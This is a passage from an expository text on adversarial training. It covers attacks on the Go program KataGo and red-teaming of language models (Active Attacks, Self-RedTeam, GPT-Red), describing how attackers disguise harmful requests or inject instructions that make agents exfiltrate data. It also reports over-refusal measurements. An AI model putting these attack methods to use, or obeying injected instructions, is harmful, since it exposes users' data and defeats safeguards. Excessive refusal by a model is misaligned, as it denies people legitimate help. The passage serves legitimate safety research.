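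In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) describes repairing the runner by training it for another 20 million time steps, with half the episodes against the first blocker and half against a normal opponent. He took the second blocker's change of tactic as a sign that the runner had become meaningfully more robust, and he recommended repeating the repair.

The second blocker won at least as often as the first, though, so the repair at most changed how the blocker had to win. A single repair also can't show whether the failures run out after a few rounds. Researchers have since taken this cycle of attack and repair much further in Go.

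### How adversaries beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of opposing stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when these studies began, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Recent versions play at a superhuman level with 64 visits.

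In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. Each adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A network with random parameters loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so training began against early versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a later version or to one that searched more.

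The first adversary trained for 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 processor), or 0.13% of KataGo's training. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing. The adversary then passed too, ending the game while it was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues patched this with a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched KataGo.

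Repeating the attack on the patched program took 2,223 GPU-days and produced the cyclic adversary, which wins in a different way. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and its prediction often doesn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo using 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting that takes KataGo more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

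The ring itself seems to cause the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed only in the colour of one stone, which completed or broke the ring without changing who was winning. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

Their experiments also show that KataGo's failures changed during ordinary training, before anyone had tried to repair the cyclic weakness. Attacks that worked against an early version did not transfer well to later ones, and attacks on the latest version worked against a moderately old version but not against the early one. Wang and colleagues examined games with a forerunner of the cyclic attack to find out why. The early version played more unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the threatened group. It did not seem to understand the trap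 any better than later versions, so training that made KataGo stronger may have removed a habit that protected it by accident.

### KataGo trains on the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its practice games from hand-picked positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other dangerous rings. By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits, which by the 3/n rule puts its true win rate below 0.75% with 95% confidence.

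That figure does not measure performance against other adversaries. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the cyclic adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it then won 47% of 400 games against the same version of KataGo at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

The repair did make KataGo harder to exploit, since each gain in the attacker's win rate now took more computation. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that with much more of this training, attacks would require too much computation. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions that had received more than twice as much of this training.

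Two adversaries first attacked the December 2023 version of KataGo. One, fine-tuned from the previous cyclic adversary, again captured rings and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other, called the gift adversary, started from a much earlier checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It won 91% of games at 512 visits with a new exploit. KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones, as if KataGo could then capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group of the adversary's stones that seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a signal that marks the forbidden moves.

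In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all of its 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which built larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

| KataGo version | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training as a share of KataGo's |
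|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic with larger rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

(Wang and colleagues put the first share at 14%, because they had a lower estimate of KataGo's training.)

The last column includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from, which is the right measure for an attacker starting from scratch. An attacker who already has the earlier adversary needs much less compute. The last attack took only 293 further GPU-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's training. Between December 2023 and May 2024, KataGo itself trained for about 8,000 GPU-days, nearly all of it on ordinary games.

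The weakness does not decline steadily across the table, but the table isn't a fair measure of the trend because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time and faced different amounts of search. It does show that none of the repairs protected against the whole class of cyclic attacks. A human amateur can defend against all of these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring first. In May 2024, the KataGo project began releasing larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack.

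### Nine rounds of repair

KataGo's developer had only a few adversaries to train against, and he kept the share of adversarial games small to protect KataGo's ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran the loop of attacking and patching themselves, starting from the June 2022 version and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then fine-tuned that adversary against the repaired program.

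The repairs took 282 GPU-days and the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as many. After each repair, KataGo using 256 visits soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. It rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play badly by ordinary standards. It also stayed resistant to the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games from all of them.

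The ninth adversary, trained against the final version, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The attack took 1,005 GPU-days and, like all the others, captured a ring. The rings differed mainly in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them, which hardly matters to a human defender.

The researchers also trained a separate adversary that had not trained against the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where it stopped improving. With less search, the repairs did not slow the attack. After 500 GPU-days, this adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the unrepaired program. The loop therefore gave partial protection, mainly when KataGo searched a lot.

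This protection made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the unrepaired version won 66% of its games against the version that had gone through nine repairs.

In three of the rounds, the new adversary did poorly against the repaired program once the program used at least 16 visits. The ninth adversary later beat all of these versions, even when they searched a lot, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on a weak attack. Tseng and colleagues would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier results that these versions were robust. A failed attack can mean that the policy is safe or that the adversary's training went badly, and the adversary's win rate alone does not show which.

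In these experiments, repair mostly exposed weaknesses that an easier exploit had hidden. The ninth adversary, trained on the final version, succeeded against every earlier one, which would be unlikely if the repairs had created the later failures. The adversary with the oblong rings also beat older versions of KataGo, and Wu found that older networks misjudged the positions that the gift adversary creates. The blocker that tripped the repaired runner could beat the original runner as well.

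Some evidence also points to real change. Fine-tuning the cyclic adversary against the repaired May 2023 version of KataGo adapted it to that version but cut its win rate against the June 2022 version from 97% to 56%. A tester who keeps only the newest adversary may therefore lose a good test for old failures.

### A different kind of network

Repairs might fail to generalise because of the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

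Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days and estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After about 410 GPU-days of fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They also cite concurrent work in which a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network resisted cyclic positions better than a purely convolutional network but remained vulnerable.

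Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness, although a larger transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that faces only opponents with its own blind spots may never play the games that would reveal them. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since both types of network learned through self-play.

Because repairs took much less compute than attacks, Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to produce many different attacks. A Go program might become fully robust if it could train on enough different attacks.

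### Active Attacks

A round of attack on a language model can take hours of processor time instead of months, but the attacks tend to be too similar. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) uses repair to make them more varied. The attacker is a language model that writes short prompts, and the victim is another that answers them. The attacker's reward is the probability that the answer is harmful, as estimated by a classifier, Llama Guard 2.

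An attacker that simply maximised the reward would repeat its best prompt. Yun and colleagues instead build on GFlowNets, a training method that aims to produce each prompt x with a probability proportional to

p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

Here p₀(x) is the probability of the prompt under the attacker's starting model, which favours natural language, r(x) is the average reward, and β is 0.1 in the experiments. In theory every kind of successful prompt keeps some share of the attacks, but the share can be small. If two kinds of prompt are equally natural and have rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, the first is e³, or about 20, times as likely, so the second makes up only about 5% of the attacks. In practice, the attackers often stayed within a single category of harm.

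If the victim learns to refuse the first kind and its reward drops to 0.1, the second kind becomes e⁵, or about 150, times as likely as the first. Active Attacks produces this effect repeatedly:

1. The attacker writes prompts and learns from a replay buffer that stores them with their rewards. The program also copies every sufficiently successful prompt into a global dataset.
2. After 1,000 training steps, the program asks the victim to refuse each prompt in the global dataset, then fine-tunes it on these refusals.
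3. The program resets the attacker to its starting parameters and empties the replay buffer, but keeps the global dataset.
4. The new attacker trains against the updated victim, and the cycle repeats until the attackers have trained for 5,000 steps in total.

The buffer has to be emptied because its rewards were measured on the earlier victim. If they stayed, the new attacker would learn to write prompts that no longer work. The global dataset, by contrast, keeps old attacks for the final repair. Another copy of the attacker then learns to imitate prompts from all the rounds, and the victim trains on 1,024 prompts that this copy writes. Without this step, the final victim would mainly have learned to resist attacks from the latest round.

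Almost all the computation again went into the attack. With a victim of 1.5 billion parameters, training the attacker took 22 hours and 34 minutes, and the periodic repairs added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or about 6%.

### What the results for Active Attacks measure

Yun and colleagues trained one victim on prompts from Active Attacks and another on prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet attacker, then tested each on the other method's attacks. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the GFlowNet-trained victim, while the GFlowNet attacker's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the victim trained on Active Attacks.

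The paper describes this as a more than 400-fold improvement, but that ratio is imprecise. If each of the three runs tested 1,024 prompts, 0.07% is about two successes in total, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly. The 31.28% also has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across the runs. Both rates come from the smallest victim. Averaged over all four victims, the rates were about 28% and 0.2%, so the advantage is still large and consistent.

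The other main result is the average defence rate, the share of attack prompts that did not produce a harmful answer. It was 99.71% after training on Active Attacks and 91.00% after training on ordinary GFlowNet attacks. The averages cover six sources of attacks:

| Source of the test attacks | No repair | Trained on GFlowNet attacks | Trained on Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker prompted with examples | 98.1% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
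| Attacker trained on existing harmful prompts | 98.5% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Simple reinforcement learning | 7.9% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 18.5% | 83.6% | 99.3% |
| GFlowNet | 3.5% | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Active Attacks | 11.3% | 71.9% | 99.6% |

The first two rows add almost nothing to the comparison, because the victims resisted these attacks even without repair. More than half the gap between the averages comes from the last row, where one victim had trained on attacks from the same source as the test. But Active Attacks also led on the attacks from reinforcement learning, which neither victim had trained on. This is better evidence that its collection covers more kinds of failure.

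The defence rates measure resistance to attacks that the attackers had already learned to produce. Yun and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against the final victim. In Go, that test changed the conclusion. KataGo had beaten the original cyclic adversary in all 400 games, but fine-tuning the adversary made the attack work again. A victim with a defence rate of 99.71% could therefore still have many failures that another round would find.

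The classifier, Llama Guard 2, is a second weakness in the evidence. It supplied the attacker's reward, judged the final tests and sorted the prompts into the categories that Yun and colleagues used to measure variety. An attacker can raise its reward by finding the classifier's errors as well as the victim's. The listed successes include an ordinary medical question that the classifier flagged as specialised advice. Training a victim to refuse such questions raises its defence rate without making it safer.

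Yun and colleagues repeated the attack with another classifier and again found more successful and more varied prompts than with a GFlowNet alone. But they replaced the first classifier with the second in training, so the repeat did not independently check the original successes. The success rate for Active Attacks in this comparison, 87.35% with a standard deviation of 0.15, is identical to the one in a separate experiment on different attackers, possibly because of a copying error.

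The repaired 1.5-billion-parameter victim did about as well as before on six tests of general knowledge and reasoning. This rules out a general collapse in ability, but the tests do not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

The victim models attacked directly had between 1.5 billion and about 7 billion parameters. Yun and colleagues also trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on prompts collected from the smallest victim, and these models resisted 97% to 99% of the attacks. The test attacks also came from the smallest victim, so the result shows that the repairs transfer to larger models, which may still have other failures. The prompts were at most 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the answers at most 30, so the experiments could not find failures that depend on a long document, a conversation or the later part of an answer.

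### Resetting the adversary or fine-tuning it

After a repair, the tester can fine-tune the old adversary or restart from an earlier checkpoint. Tseng and colleagues attacked two victims both ways, starting from an early checkpoint that had learned to beat KataGo without search but had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, and from a late adversary that already used it.

| Victim | Starting point | Further GPU-days | Result |
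|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Early | 1,700 | Gift exploit, 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Late | 1,100 | Cyclic, 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo after nine repairs | Early | 1,240 | Cyclic, 81% at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096 |
| KataGo after nine repairs | Late, original adversary | 210 | Cyclic, 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096 |
| KataGo after nine repairs | Late, eighth adversary | 1,005 | Cyclic, 59% at 4,096 visits |

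Fine-tuning works well when a repair has blocked the known version of an exploit but not its close relatives. The adversary can already lure KataGo into building a ring and only has to find a shape that KataGo still misjudges. The late start in the fourth row took about a sixth as much further training as the early start in the third row, with a similar result. Late starts also produced all the attacks that still worked against heavy search. But every late start led to another cyclic attack, and fine-tuning got stuck in three of the nine rounds.

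An early start gives the adversary more freedom to find a different exploit. One early start led to the gift attack, but the one in the third row rediscovered the cyclic attack in another form. This also isn't a clean comparison, because each row is a single training run and the adversaries moved on to stronger opponents at different rates.

The attacker's starting point also matters. The pass and cyclic adversaries started from random parameters and had to learn almost everything, which worked only because they began against weak opponents. Active Attacks resets its attacker to a model that can still write fluent prompts, so the attacker loses only what it learned about earlier victims. Tseng and colleagues tried starting an adversary from KataGo's own parameters, but it made no progress in 50 million training steps, so a strong player is evidently not always a good starting point for learning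 to exploit a weakness.

Resetting also helps only if the victim has changed enough. If the easiest failures are still there, a new attacker will probably find them again. Active Attacks therefore repairs the victim before each reset. Yun and colleagues compared the whole procedure with a method that used neither step, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the resets.

Fine-tuning the old adversary is a good first test of a repaired policy, because it quickly shows whether the repair covers small variations of the known attack. If that fails, or once further repair has dealt with the variations, training from an earlier checkpoint is more likely to find another kind of failure. Both tests were necessary for the December 2023 version of KataGo, since only fine-tuning showed that the cyclic attack still worked and only the earlier checkpoint led to the gift exploit.

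## Training the adversary and the policy together

Training a new adversary to completion after every repair takes a lot of compute. In the nine rounds of repair in Go, the attacks took about 18 times as much as the repairs. In joint training, the adversary and the policy instead learn in the same run, each improving a little at a time against the current version of the other.

### The minimax objective

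Ordinary training tries to lower p(θ), the average failure probability under the natural distribution. In joint training the adversary has its own parameters, written φ, which determine its test distribution Q_φ(x). The policy's failure rate on the adversary's tests is

J(θ,φ) = Σ Q_φ(x) · f(x,θ), summed over all inputs x.

The adversary adjusts φ to raise J, and the policy adjusts θ to lower it. Together they face the minimax problem

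min over θ of [ max over φ of J(θ,φ) ].

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so an adversary that can choose any distribution does best by testing only the input with the highest failure probability. The policy then has to lower its worst-case failure probability rather than its average. In the table of starting poses near the beginning, the highest failure probability fell from 40% (a deep crouch) to 5% (leaning back), a factor of eight, while the ordinary risk fell by a factor of almost 80.

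Improving the worst case can make performance in ordinary use worse. Suppose further training cut the fall rate from 5% to 4% when starting in a backward lean, but raised it from 0.01% to 1% when starting upright. The worst case would improve, but falls in ordinary use would become about 16 times as common. Engineers who train against an adversary therefore usually keep some ordinary inputs in the training data.

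Pinto, Davidson and colleagues applied this formulation to simulated robots in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their adversary learned to destabilise the robot by pushing it, and the adversary and the robot's controller took turns learning over many short phases. Controllers trained this way coped better with changes in mass and friction than those trained without an adversary.

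### One joint update

In its simplest form, a joint update has four steps:

1. The adversary draws a batch of inputs from Q_φ.
2. The current policy runs on each input, and a judge records C = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
3. The training program changes φ to make the inputs that caused failures more likely, and changes θ to make the policy's successful behaviour more likely.
4. The next batch uses the new versions of both.

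In a common form of reinforcement learning, an input x contributes (C − C̄) · ∇log Q_φ(x) to the adversary's gradient, where C is 1 if the policy fails on x and 0 otherwise, and C̄ is the batch's failure rate. If the policy fails on every input in a batch or on none, C equals C̄ for each input and the adversary learns nothing from that batch. If the policy fails on one input in 1,000, 94% of 64-input batches contain no failures. The adversary therefore needs a policy that it can beat some of the time. When joint training goes well, the two stay close enough in strength for both to keep learning.

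Solving the minimax problem exactly would require finding the best adversary for every version of the policy. A joint update replaces that search with one small improvement to the adversary. Each update takes much less computation, but the policy may never face the strongest attack on its current version. A low J at the end of training means only that this adversary has stopped finding failures.

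### One language model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, which uses a single language model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role.

Each game starts from a seed prompt, which is either a harmful request or a harmless one that resembles it. For example, a harmful seed might be a request for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart a request for a program that reads public ones. The attacker rewrites a harmful seed to disguise its purpose, or rewrites a harmless seed to look suspicious while staying harmless. The attacker reasons in private before writing, and the defender sees only the finished prompt. The defender also reasons in private before it answers.

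Liu and colleagues drew 26,000 seed prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrote half of each kind, and the defender received the rest unchanged, so it also trained on plain requests.

A classifier called WildGuard labels whether the prompt and the answer are each harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The program computes rewards for both roles from these labels and updates the shared parameters. Although the roles have opposite goals, their learning signals don't cancel, because one changes the probabilities of attack prompts and the other those of answers. Liu and colleagues found it important to rescale the rewards separately for each role. They stopped training after 200 steps, which took two to four hours on four GPUs.

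Sharing parameters between the attacker and defender saves memory, but behavior learned in one role can spread to the other. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker refused to write attacks about 25% of the time, probably because its earlier safety training carried over. Attackers based on Qwen models refused about 0.1% of the time or less. The defender may also retain what it learned as an attacker after training, which matters if its developer releases it.

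### Rewards that discourage blanket refusal

If every training prompt were harmful, a defender could earn the highest possible reward by refusing everything, since a refusal is never a harmful answer. Self-RedTeam therefore includes harmless prompts and rewards the defender both for giving a harmless answer and for refusing when, and only when, the prompt is harmful. The table shows the defender's total reward if each part is worth 1 point when correct and −1 when wrong.

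| Prompt, as judged | Answer | Harmlessness | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless and responsive | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless, a defender that always refuses earns 1 point on average, compared with 2 for one that responds correctly to every prompt. The attacker's reward for the game is the opposite of the defender's, so the attacker also gains when the defender refuses a harmless prompt. The attacker earns an extra reward for keeping a harmful seed prompt harmful, or a harmless one harmless, when rewriting it. Both roles earn a further reward for keeping their private reasoning separate from their output.

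Adversarial training needs to be checked for over-refusal. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training, made Llama-3.1-8B refuse almost every harmful request in three tests. But it also cut the share of harmless prompts the model answered in one test from 92.4% to 0.4%. Training with Self-RedTeam instead raised that share to 94.8%.

### Why an equilibrium would be safe

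Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of this game. A reward model gives each answer a score between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer scores −1, a safe answer at least 0, and a refusal exactly 0. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. The game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Let V be the average score at an equilibrium.

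1. The defender could refuse every prompt and score 0. If V were below 0, it would do better by switching to constant refusal. At an equilibrium it cannot do better by switching, so V is at least 0.
2. The attacker could send the same prompt every time. If the defender scored below V on some prompt, the attacker would do better by sending only that one. So the defender scores at least V on every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends.
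3. The defender therefore scores at least 0 on every prompt. An unsafe answer would score −1, so all its answers are safe.

The proof requires only that the defender can refuse, which almost any language model can learn to do. The defender doesn't need a good answer to every attack.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Both sides change at every update, and small improvements by each need not lead to a point where neither can improve. The share of harmless answers levelled off near 100% during training, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way still gave harmful answers to 37% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak's test set. Near-perfect results against the training attacker therefore did not mean that the model had the universal safety the theorem describes.

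The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Language models usually sample their answers, so the third step guarantees only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0. If a prompt produces a harmful answer with probability f and a perfect one otherwise, its average score is −f + (1 − f) = 1 − 2f, which is at least 0 whenever f is at most one half. A defender could answer some prompt harmfully 40% of the time and still score 0.2 on it. An attacker whose usual prompts score 0 has no reason to switch to that prompt, so the failure can remain at equilibrium.

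"Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the reward model. If the classifier misses some kind of harm, the defender can give harmful answers of that kind at an equilibrium without losing reward. To test whether their results depended on one classifier, Liu and colleagues trained a model with Qwen3Guard instead and evaluated it with the original tests. It did better than the model trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 measures. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from exploiting WildGuard's errors, though two classifiers can miss the same harms.

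The rewards used in training also differ from those in the theorem. In the table above, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge considers harmless scores 0, so a score of at least 0 no longer implies safety. Liu and colleagues suggest treating the extra rewards as restrictions on which strategies are allowed, and argue that the theorem then applies unchanged. But one of their restrictions forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the constant refusal used in the first step of the proof. Another requires that the attacker can still write harmless prompts, so the attacker may not be allowed to send the same harmful prompt every time, as the second step requires.

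A different assumption could repair the first step. If the defender could learn to refuse every harmful prompt and answer every other one well, it would score 2 on all of them. If the attacker could still choose any prompt, the same reasoning would then show that the defender scores 2 on every prompt at an equilibrium. But the model's ability to learn to be a nearly perfect defender is much less certain than its ability to refuse.

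### Training only one side

Liu and colleagues trained another attacker against a fixed defender to test whether the attacker benefits from a changing opponent. Attacks from this attacker-only method kept succeeding but became repetitive. GPT-4o sorted about 250 late attacks from each method into 35 known tactics. It put 86.3% of the attacker-only attacks (214 of 248) under one tactic, embedding the request in a detailed story or context. With self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8%.

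The effective number of tactics, which is 4 when attacks are divided equally among four tactics, was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker-only method. Three tactics still made up 82% of self-play's attacks. Self-play's prompts were also 17.8% more varied by a separate measure based on how similar their meanings were.

A likely reason for the difference is that a fixed defender never learns to resist a successful tactic, so training gives the attacker little incentive to find another. The attacker-only method also drifted from its task. By the end, only about 60% of its rewritten prompts still matched their seed prompts in being harmful or harmless. Some of its success may therefore come from changing the request instead of disguising it.

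Liu and colleagues also argue that self-play finds new kinds of attack, because its attacks are much less predictable to the original model. Their main text attributes the comparison figure to the attacker-only method, but an appendix shows that it comes from the untrained model. The result therefore shows that training changed the attacks, but not that training both sides together changed them more than training the attacker alone.

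They compared training the defender through self-play with training it by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. Both methods in the table also trained the model on its own answers to ordinary requests, to preserve its conversational ability. The figures are the shares of disguised harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | WildJailbreak: original | Fixed prompts | Self-play | HarmBench: original | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
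|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 26.5% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 27.8% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 25.9% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 65.4% | 26.0% | 22.1% |

Self-play did better than training on fixed prompts for all five models on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds. It did better for three models on HarmBench, an unrelated collection. On a third collection, made up of widely shared jailbreak prompts, training on fixed prompts did slightly better for four models. So self-play's advantage was clearest on attacks related to the training data.

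The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a responsive attacker. According to the paper, the fixed prompts were plain requests, so the defender trained on them saw no disguised ones. Self-play also produced 50% more training examples. A frozen attacker that rewrote the same seeds would have been a better control, because it would have shown whether the attacker needs to learn or only needs to supply disguised requests.

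The paper's main claim is a reduction in attack success of up to 95%. For Llama, the rate of harmful answers fell by that much on plain harmful requests, from 6.3% to 0.3%. Many disguised requests still got harmful answers, as the table shows.

Attacks spread over a conversation remained the most successful. Liu and colleagues used X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans over several turns, to pursue 50 harmful goals with ten plans for each. It achieved 38 goals (76%) against the original 14-billion-parameter model and 33 (66%) after self-play. If two equally robust models differed on five goals, the same model would do better on all five about once in 16 comparisons, so this small improvement could be due to chance. X-Teaming's success rate fell further on the smallest model, from 88% to 62%. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate of an attack that repeatedly revises a single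 prompt fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. Self-RedTeam trains only on single exchanges, which may explain why its protection carried over poorly to longer conversations.

### Games that are not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. Some systems that train two models together aren't zero-sum, and some also change what the second model does.

AdvGame, which Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues introduced in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-Cooperative Games* (2025), trains a separate attacker and defender, each with its own objective. Its judge compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one. If a judge marks every answer on some subject 0.2 points too low, the error cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. This should make it harder for either model to earn rewards by exploiting the judge's errors, though errors that favour one answer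 over the other remain.

The proof for Self-RedTeam doesn't apply to such a game. Its second step assumes that the attacker will switch to any prompt on which the defender scores worse. If the attacker has goals other than lowering the defender's score, it may have no reason to switch.

In *DuoGuard* (2025), Deng, Yang and colleagues train a prompt generator against a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. The classifier is a filter placed around a language model, so training it leaves the language model unchanged. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the attacker with an adviser, a model that suggests how to make another model's answers safer or more helpful. The adviser earns a reward when its suggestions improve the answer. It can keep correcting answers after training, but it does not search for prompts that cause failures.

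### GPT-Red

OpenAI applied joint training on a far larger scale to GPT-Red, its attacker for prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues started both sides from models that could already reason well. Each iteration has seven steps:

1. The program picks a task, such as answering a question from a set of files, and one of several defenders.
2. It chooses where the attacker may insert text and what the attacker must make the defender do, for example send private data to an outside address.
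3. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender, revises them and submits one. The program discards the defender's responses to the trial attacks.
4. The program checks that the submitted attack follows the rules and gives an invalid one no reward.
5. It inserts the attack at the chosen point, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. It scores both sides.
7. It updates both by reinforcement learning.

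In the prompt-injection tasks, the attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns a reward only if it ignores the attack and completes the original task. If it ignores the attack but abandons the task, neither side earns a reward, so this game isn't zero-sum either. Requiring the defender to complete the task serves the same purpose as Self-RedTeam's harmless prompts, because it makes refusing all work a losing strategy.

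Unlike Self-RedTeam, GPT-Red is a separate model from the defenders. OpenAI does not release it, which keeps its attack skills out of the models the public can use.

### Repeated queries to the defender

The third step lets GPT-Red send a trial attack to the defender, which Self-RedTeam's attacker cannot do. GPT-Red sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, often with the probabilities of the words it produced. These probabilities can show that a failed attack came close to succeeding, just as the height of the humanoid's head can show that it came close to falling. GPT-Red can also write programs that test many variations at once.

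Wallace and colleagues measured the value of this feedback using a frozen attacker that had not been trained for the task. The attacker either wrote N independent attacks or sent N attacks in sequence, adapting to each response. They counted a test case as broken if at least one attack worked. With the same number of queries, the sequential attacker broke more cases, and its lead grew with more queries.

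If none of an attacker's usual ideas works on a particular case, another hundred independent attempts will probably fail too. An attacker that sees the policy's responses can try different ones.

Most of this search takes place within a single training example, so every update of GPT-Red requires many runs of a defender. Wallace and colleagues say the total compute was roughly what OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on recent production models in the GPT-5 series. They call the training the largest documented safety run on a language model, but they give no absolute figure for compute. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's parameters and also trained on ordinary tasks to keep its general abilities.

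### How the two sides changed during training

Wallace and colleagues studied how training progressed in smaller experiments with a less capable defender. In each task, the defender had an instruction from its developer, such as never to reveal a secret number, and the attacker tried to make it break that instruction by writing a message with less authority. The attacker was a model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse requests, which avoided the reluctance that Liu and colleagues saw in Llama.

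In these experiments, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a class of attack. Simple attempts to override the developer's instructions appeared early, followed later by more elaborate attacks, including text that imitates the defender's own reasoning.

These dips show that the two sides were responding to each other, but the success rate alone can't tell us whether the defender became safer. A constant rate of 30% could mean that both sides were improving equally fast or that neither was improving. Wallace and colleagues therefore also tested the defender on attacks kept out of training, and its robustness to them rose almost steadily.

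They ran the same tests on defenders trained against two frozen attackers, only one of which could query the defender. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The frozen attacker that could query the defender also responded to the current defender, so it served as a control that the Self-RedTeam experiments lacked. Training the attacker therefore helped beyond what feedback alone provided. The result comes from one family of tasks, so the advantage might be larger or smaller for agents that browse the web or write code.

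Wallace and colleagues also report that attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to repeat one kind of attack. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding, though the GPT-Red paper does not include the data. Training against a single learning defender did not always prevent repetition either, so GPT-Red trained against several.

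### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

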